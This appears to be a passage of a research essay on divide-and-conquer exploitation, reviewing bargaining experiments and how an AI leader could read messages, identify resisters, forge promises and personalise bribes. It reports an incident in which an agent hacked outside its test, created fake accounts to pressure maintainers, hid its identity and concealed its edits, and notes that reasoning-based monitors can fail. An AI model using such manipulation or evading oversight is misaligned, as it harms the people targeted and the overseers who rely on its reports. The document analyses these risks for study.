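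Sanfey and colleagues do not name anyone who received the computer's share. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* describes a later version of the task in which the experimenters told participants that the computer's winnings would return to the laboratory's funds. A responder who believes them has nobody to punish, since rejecting the offer costs her money and takes none from anyone else. She might therefore accept a low offer even if it annoyed her as much as the same offer from a person would have.

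### Bargaining with AI

More recent experiments have found smaller differences. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) showed 626 people a single offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. About half believed it came from another participant, and the rest believed it came from a recently developed AI. Responders rejected 62.5 percent of the offers they thought came from a person and 50.8 percent of those they thought came from the AI.

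In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied bargaining with a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their 78 participants at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds of a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split 100 points. Each round allowed at most three proposals, and the points lost value after each rejection. Responders rejected first offers below 50 points at nearly the same rate whether a person (14.7 percent) or the AI (14.0 percent) had made them, even though nobody received the AI's points.

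These are the main rejection rates:

| Experiment | Offer | From a person | From a machine | Who received the machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | $2 of $10 | 47% | 16% | No person named |
| Sanfey and colleagues | $1 of $10 | 61% | 34% | No person named |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 10 cents of $1 | 62.5% | 50.8% | No person named |
| Fu and colleagues | Under 50 of 100 points | 14.7% | 14.0% | Nobody |
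| Fu and colleagues, shared earnings | Under 50 of 100 points | Not applicable | 2.4% | Possibly another participant |

The lack of a difference in Osaka is weak evidence that people punish machines as much as they punish each other. The offers were much milder, because the AI almost always offered 40 points. People rejected only 15 unfair offers from other people and 18 from the AI. Even if every decision had come from a different person, these numbers would be consistent with a true difference of nine percentage points in either direction.

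Those 18 rejections still show that some people will accept a loss to refuse a machine's offer. A responder's points were worth only 40 percent as much in the second stage, so even a counteroffer that gave her all 100 would have just matched the 40 she had turned down. In all 18 cases, the responder proposed a split that would leave her worse off than if she had accepted, although rejecting the offer took no money from any other person.

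Rejections of an AI's low offers are weak evidence of what a beneficiary would do. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that people reject low offers partly to punish bad intentions and partly because they dislike unequal outcomes, and that an AI proposer weakens only the first motive. A responder offered 10 cents is far behind the proposer, but a beneficiary is ahead of everybody, so only the wish to punish is likely to motivate her. If dislike of being behind accounted for 40 of the 62.5 percentage points, the drop of 11.7 points would mean that about half of the rejections meant as punishment had disappeared.

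Some experiments have found people less forgiving of machines than of humans. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Borthakur and others in which people playing a repeated ultimatum game rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans, and a 2022 experiment by Erlei and others in which many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money.

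Borthakur's participants were also less likely to reject offers that favoured them when the offers came from an AI. If responders in the resistance game behaved the same way, a machine leader would face more opposition from victims and less from beneficiaries. The leader would gain from that combination, because a victim who challenges alone cannot hurt it.

People who play repeated rounds with an AI may also reject its offers in the hope of training it to make fairer ones. Vijayakumar and colleagues used a single round partly because people in earlier, longer games had tried this. A beneficiary who expected the AI to learn from her behaviour might resist for the same reason, even if she was not angry at it.

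### Whether people punish the machine's owner

In another treatment, Fu and colleagues gave each participant a 50 percent chance of being paid for the points an AI had earned against another participant, instead of her own points. Rejecting an AI's offer could therefore reduce someone else's pay. Responders rejected only 3 of 126 unfair offers (2.4 percent), compared with 14.0 percent when nobody received the AI's points.

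People thus seem to have spared the human who stood to gain from the AI's earnings. But that person had not sent the AI to take anything. The result may not apply to a company that deploys an AI to extract money from its customers, because the company has made the kind of choice that people punish in a human leader.

Resistance would be harder to achieve if a beneficiary cared about the owner who receives the AI's earnings. Suppose she values each unit of the owner's income at 0.1 of her own and feels no anger. Joint resistance then costs her 2 directly, and the owner's loss is equivalent to losing another 0.8 of her own income. She would resist out of sympathy for the victim alone only if she valued each unit of the victim's income at more than 0.47 of her own, compared with 0.33 if she were indifferent to the owner's income.

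Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a human received the algorithm's earnings. Participants both made and responded to offers, so they could give up money to be generous, by offering more, or to punish, by rejecting an offer. The overall finding therefore does not show that people punish the human who receives the earnings.

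Other results suggest that people treat each other worse when an AI makes the decisions. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all decreased in two-player games when ChatGPT took over the other player's decision. In Osaka, too, people offered human opponents an average of 41.7 points and the AI 38.2. But being less generous to a machine is different from paying to punish it, since a beneficiary who feels little obligation to an AI could still readily take its money.

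*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people consider appropriate when a language model acts on a person's behalf. People considered it equally appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model and from a human. When the recipient had no chance to respond, they judged a low offer more harshly if it came from a language model. They were also less accepting of a language model's offer when it gave the recipient more than half, which suggests some discomfort with being unfairly favoured by a machine. A beneficiary of divide-and-conquer exploitation might share that discomfort. However, people give up nothing by disapproving of an offer, and Borthakur's participants accepted favourable offers from an AI more readily than from people.

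### Seeing intentions in a machine

If anger depends on seeing a bad intention, people who think of an AI as having intentions should punish it more. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. After the bargaining in Osaka, participants who had faced an AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced people, and less often reported rejecting or retaliating against unfair offers. In the last five rounds, responders were significantly less likely to accept unfair offers from people than from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders came to see the human offers as deliberate as they gained experience.

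Vijayakumar and colleagues asked responders how far they thought the proposer had relied on reason or on feeling. Responders saw the AI as more driven by reason, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to accept its offer. However, they answered after deciding on the offer, so some may have described the proposer in a way that justified their choice. Believing that the AI relies on reason is also different from believing that it has no intentions.

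A better test would describe the same AI in different ways. According to *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), Globig and others found that people responded to an AI delegate more as they would to a human when it was described as having intentions. That work concerned cooperation, but if the effect extends to punishment, the way a company presents its AI could affect how angry people are when the AI treats someone badly.

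Attributing intentions to a proposer can also make people more lenient. *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making* describes a brain-stimulation experiment in which some proposers had no fairer split available. Participants who did not believe they were dealing with real people rejected more of these offers than participants who did. The two groups responded similarly to ordinary unfair offers. A possible explanation is that people excuse a proposer who had no better option, but only if they think the proposer is a real person. The comparison was exploratory, so it mainly suggests a hypothesis.

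In the resistance game, a human leader can't claim that he had no choice, because he could have taken nothing. A beneficiary might think that an AI following its owner's instructions had no real choice, and be angry at the owner instead. She would then have as much reason to resist as before if the owner loses when the AI does, but less reason if he doesn't.

### One AI and two people

In nearly all of these experiments, one person faced one machine, with nobody else to defend or rely on. No published experiment appears to have put an AI in the leader's role against two people who could resist it together.

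The most closely related experiment, by Godazgar and colleagues, had groups of three bargain over 12 points. Any two players could split the points and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree on a split. Every player was a person, but the experimenters labelled some of them as AI on the other players' screens. The analysis covers 2,234 people, who stayed in the same groups for ten rounds. Afterwards, only 9 percent said they had doubted that the players labelled AI were AI systems.

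Players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less than players labelled Human in the same groups. In first proposals, players labelled Human who faced one Human and one AI offered an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Of the two-player deals that these players joined, 62.9 percent were with the other Human, a figure that counts each deal between two Humans twice, once for each partner. Counting every deal once, about 46 percent of two-player deals in these groups left out the AI, compared with 33 percent if the labels had made no difference.

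The disadvantage was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a person or as autonomous. Players labelled Human earned 14.8 pence more per round than those labelled AI in the first case and 16.0 pence more in the second. A person who sends an AI to bargain for him may therefore earn less because other people are reluctant to deal with it.

People in this experiment tended to side with each other against a supposed AI, but they gave up few or no points by doing so. In two-player deals, players kept an average of 5.3 points with a Human partner and 5.4 with an AI partner, a difference that could be due to chance. In the divide-and-conquer game, by contrast, a beneficiary has to give up 2 of her 9 points to side with the victim. The player labelled AI also had no special power and had not taken anything from anyone. The experiment therefore measures whom people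 prefer to deal with, not whether they would give up points to punish a machine that has wronged someone else.

That preference may also depend on whom people agree with. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025), 500 people divided resources between themselves and a human or AI agent in a task that involved estimating numbers of dots. They treated humans and AI agents similarly, but were more generous to an agent whose decisions matched their own. If this carries over to the resistance game, the victim's being human may not be enough to win the support of a beneficiary who often agrees with the AI and seldom with the victim.

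## What changes when the leader is an AI

The most developed argument that AI could divide people against each other is about the companies that build it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing workers. Some members, such as artists and writers, are already losing income, while others will lose theirs later. Uniting requires each member to give something up now, any member can veto it, and the benefits of victory come only later.

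The movement and its opponent fight a series of battles until one has lost all its ground. If the opponent is five times as strong but split into ten parts, then by Park and Tegmark's formula the movement wins about half of the time when it is united and one time in six when it is split in two. A member therefore gains from unity only if victory is worth more to her than about three times what she must give up to unite. She may refuse because she cares little about the future, underestimates the harm, or thinks the outcome is already settled. The member most like a beneficiary is the one Park and Tegmark call collaborationist, who expects to gain if AI wins and would veto unity even if she had to give up nothing for it.

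But nobody in this model pays her, and her expectation may be wrong. Park and Tegmark's evidence consists of historical cases and public statements by AI executives, which they say do not prove any intent to divide.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It describes AI assistants that emotionally manipulate their users and give them biased information while taking over more of their decisions, as well as systems that develop weapons and use them for extortion. These methods rely on deception and threats, whereas a leader who divides and conquers actually pays the beneficiary.

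No published experiment appears to have given an AI the leader's role in the resistance game, or to have put language models in all three roles. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested whether language models respond to the size of the risk and to each other's behaviour in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) studied adversarial messages between language models in coordination games. Neither is about a leader who takes from one player and pays another. The best available evidence on an AI leader therefore comes from combining the human experiments with studies of AI in other settings.

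### Reading the responders' messages

In the closest treatments, run by Cason and Mui, participants interacted only once and the leader could read their messages. Human leaders used what they read to choose their victims. An AI that delivers people's messages or drafts their replies could have the same information even if no one decided to give it to a leader.

The sessions with private messages allow a rough estimate of what this information is worth to a leader. An AI leader that could read the messages might call off a transgression, and earn the usual 6, whenever both responders had announced resistance. It would have called off 228 of the 890 transgressions, sparing about a quarter of the victims, and met joint resistance in only 14 of the other 662. It would have earned about 7.4 on average, compared with 6.9 for leaders who could not read the messages. Leaders in sessions without any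 messages also averaged about 7.4, so reading the messages would have restored almost all the earnings that leaders lost when responders could communicate.

This assumes that responders would have written the same messages. If they knew the AI was reading them, any pair could have stopped it by saying they would resist even if they did not intend to, at least until it learned to discount such statements.

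An AI may not need to intercept messages, because people explain their plans to AI assistants. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), people discussed their contributions to a group project in private with an AI. Most of what they wrote either explained their reasons for a contribution or responded to the AI's suggestions. An assistant that served a leader could therefore learn who was thinking of resisting. This is an inference, because the participants had no opponent to hide their plans from. People who suspected the assistant could also talk to each other face to face instead.

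### Working out who resisted

Beneficiaries challenged the leader more than twice as often when Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels so that the leader could not single out a resister. An AI that recognised people by their writing or habits might remove this protection, and it would not have to be very accurate to do so.

Suppose the leader guesses which responder resisted last time and is right with probability g. It takes from the responder it picks and pays the other, and nobody resists. The one who resisted last time earns 9 − 7g on average, and the one who stayed quiet earns 2 + 7g. If the leader guesses at random, both earn 5.5. If g is 0.7, the one who resisted earns 2.8 less than the other in each later period, which is more than the 2 she gave up by joining the challenge.

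This calculation does not show that an AI could reach that accuracy. A security incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on how AI agents choose human targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It first researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. But the news site The Record reported that the agent used their public profiles, so it did not have to identify anyone who was hiding.

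The agent hid its identity, using anonymisation tools to get past checks designed to keep out bots. Responders in the laboratory always know there is a leader and see what he has done. If an AI could hide that the same system was behind several people's losses, its victims might not realise they had a common opponent. No treatment of the resistance game has tested this.

### Forged promises and false allies

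With one-word messages, joint resistance was rare unless the beneficiary announced that she would resist. Responders had no reason to doubt that she had sent the message, though they could doubt that she meant it. An AI that controlled the channel could replace her promise with an announcement that she would acquiesce, and the victim would then be much less likely to challenge.

An AI leader could also invent promises of help. If a victim believed one, they would challenge the leader alone and lose 1, while the leader would lose nothing. If this happened often enough, people might stop believing genuine promises too.

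The share of promises a leader would have to forge to stop resistance depends on who receives them. In the single encounters, beneficiaries kept their word after at least 48 percent of mutual announcements. If a share f of the promises a victim receives are forged, his chance of support is at least 0.48(1 − f), which stays above the one-in-six chance he needs until about 65 percent are forged. The beneficiary is easier to discourage. If she would give up 0.3 units of her own money to take one unit from the leader, she needs to be 71 percent sure that the victim will challenge. She should therefore stop resisting once about 29 percent of the promises she receives are forged, even if victims keep all the genuine ones.

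In AISI's incident, the agent created several fake accounts and used them to endorse its own code, to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

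The agent tried to make one person give way by faking wider support. In the resistance game, a leader might likewise persuade a victim that others had already accepted the leader's terms. To destroy trust between two responders who know each other, a leader would have to imitate a particular person convincingly, and the incident provides no evidence about that.

The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, and had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of whether it had acted as it did because it thought these people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, the model became more likely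 to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, may have attacked less often partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. Asking an AI whether it would deceive people is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it will.

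These results come from unusual conditions, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. The agent was also trying to solve a technical problem, and nobody has observed an agent using false allies to divide a group for its own gain.

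### Persuasion in private conversation

Letting responders talk freely to each other raised joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent, but the beneficiary heard only from the victim. An AI leader could also talk to the beneficiary.

Møller and colleagues studied the effect of such private conversations in a game without a leader. They recruited 1,283 people, mostly in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and could contribute any number of them to prevent a fictional flood. If contributions averaged at least 6 per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, they had an 80 percent chance of losing them. Players could not talk to each other, but in some groups each player made an initial choice, discussed it with an AI for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The AI urged either larger or smaller contributions, and in some groups it adapted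 its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about sharing.

| What the AI urged | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Larger contributions | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Larger contributions, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Smaller contributions | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Smaller contributions, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

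The personalised selfish AI lowered contributions by less than one token on average, but this reduced the success rate from 75 to 41 percent. Groups without an AI contributed only slightly more than the required 6, so a small fall was enough to make many groups fail. The participants also earned less, and the AI paid none of them, which suggests that an AI leader might get some people to acquiesce just by talking to them.

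The selfish AI's effect lasted throughout the game, while the cooperative AI's effect faded after the first round. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the design may explain part of the difference, because the selfish AI usually suggested cutting contributions by two or three tokens and the cooperative AI usually suggested adding one. The success rate was also already 75 percent, which left less room for higher contributions to improve it.

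The experiment does not show how well an AI would do against a victim who could reply to it. Its players also all gained when the group succeeded, whereas a beneficiary loses money by resisting, so an AI that urged her to acquiesce would be arguing for what benefits her financially.

AI conversations can also move people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. Conversations in favour of a real petition raised the share who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. The most effective strategy raised the share by 23.7 points.

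Signing a petition is easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, so the effects may be smaller for costly acts or for people who can ignore the AI. In an exploratory analysis, the effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of resistance, an AI could be most useful for mobilising beneficiaries who sympathise with the victim but have not yet acted. That would favour the responders, since only resistance requires them to act.

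The AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions, so an AI might improve a beneficiary's opinion of the leader without changing whether she resists, or the reverse. This limits what earlier experiments on opinions can show about resistance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two OpenAI models changed political opinions 41 and 52 percent more than a written AI message did. For one of the models, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

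### A different price for each person

The leader in the resistance game must pay every beneficiary the same 1 unit. An AI could talk privately with a very large number of people at once, as proposers did with voters in the committee experiments, and offer each a different payment.

The standard payoffs show how much a leader could gain from knowing each person's price. Let t be the payment and a the amount of her own money that a beneficiary would give up to take one unit from the leader. After an unresisted transgression, she has 8 + t and the leader has 9 − t. If she is moved only by anger and is certain that the victim will challenge, she resists when

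7 > 8 + t − a(9 − t), that is, when a > (1 + t)/(9 − t).

With the usual payment of 1, this is the familiar threshold of 1/4. Suppose that beneficiaries' values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. These are the leader's results if he can use different payments:

| What the leader can do | Share who resist | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone 1 | 58% | 3.3 |
| Pay everyone the single most profitable amount, 2.75 | 0% | 6.25 |
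| Pay each person just enough | 0% | 7.7 |
| Leave both responders alone | – | 6 |

A leader who can raise the payment but doesn't know the lowest amount each person would accept barely gains from exploitation. If he does know, he pays about 1.26 on average and gains a good deal. An AI leader could pay even less if people are less angry at machines.

No experiment has tested how accurately an AI can learn these prices. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, personalised conversations reduced group success more than general ones, but the personalisation was crude, and they do not report testing whether the two selfish versions differed. People could also exaggerate their anger to get a larger payment, unless they had to compete for it as the voters in the committee experiments did.

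Private offers could also work against the AI. They weakened the seller in one of the exclusive-contract experiments, though not consistently in others. People can compare their offers, and someone who refuses can make hers public.

An AI's offer may also be hard to believe. In the experiments, the beneficiary receives her payment automatically, but an AI that promises better treatment could break its promise once it no longer needs her. A selfish beneficiary would acquiesce in a single encounter even without the payment. But in a longer relationship, she would have Weingast's reason to resist if she expected the AI to turn on her later.

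### Distrust of an AI leader

People may be less willing to accept terms from an AI than from a human leader. In the three-player bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, people labelled as AI earned less than those labelled as human. The gap was about 22 pence per round when the other two players were labelled human, and about 12 pence when two of the three players were labelled AI. An AI leader facing two people would be in the first situation, where the gap was larger. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

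Players rarely refused to deal with the supposed AI altogether. It was part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human. About 71 percent of the gap in earnings came from the smaller amounts it received when included. In the resistance game, such distrust might lead a beneficiary to demand more money instead of siding with the victim, which would lower the break-even resistance rate. This is an inference from a game in which the supposed AI had taken nothing from anyone.

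Good behaviour might overcome the distrust. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, added a bot to groups of three people and labelled it either human or AI. Cooperation depended on the bot's behaviour, not its label. An AI leader that had treated people well for a long time might therefore face no more suspicion than a human leader when it began to take from some of them.

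### AI on the responders' side

The responders could also use an AI assistant to help them find terms that both would accept, or to warn them when a message seemed manipulative. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tessler and others, which found that AI can help people reach common ground in democratic deliberation. The cooperative AI in Møller and colleagues' own experiment also made groups more successful, at least at first.

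Møller and colleagues note growing evidence that AI does little or nothing to increase cooperation in group games. One of the works they cite is a 2026 paper that Cason, who ran the resistance experiments with Mui, wrote with Qiao, Tabarrok and Zubrickas. Its subtitle is *Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination*. Group members may share the goal of coordinating and still not follow an AI's advice on how to do it.

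In AISI's incident, the institute's security team stopped the agent without a monitoring tool built for the purpose. The team noticed unusual network traffic and ended all the runs within an hour. Staff then used automated scanning and expert review to find out what the agents had done. A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasoning can fail when that reasoning is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

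A rival AI might have its own reasons to inform the victims, for example by revealing what the leader had offered to others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people could not rely on such rivalry, because AI systems with conflicting aims might still join forces against them. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. These agents all had the same task, so their cooperation does not show what rivals would do. The leader could also buy off a rival, and the victims would then have to persuade it to give up its share, just as they would a human beneficiary.
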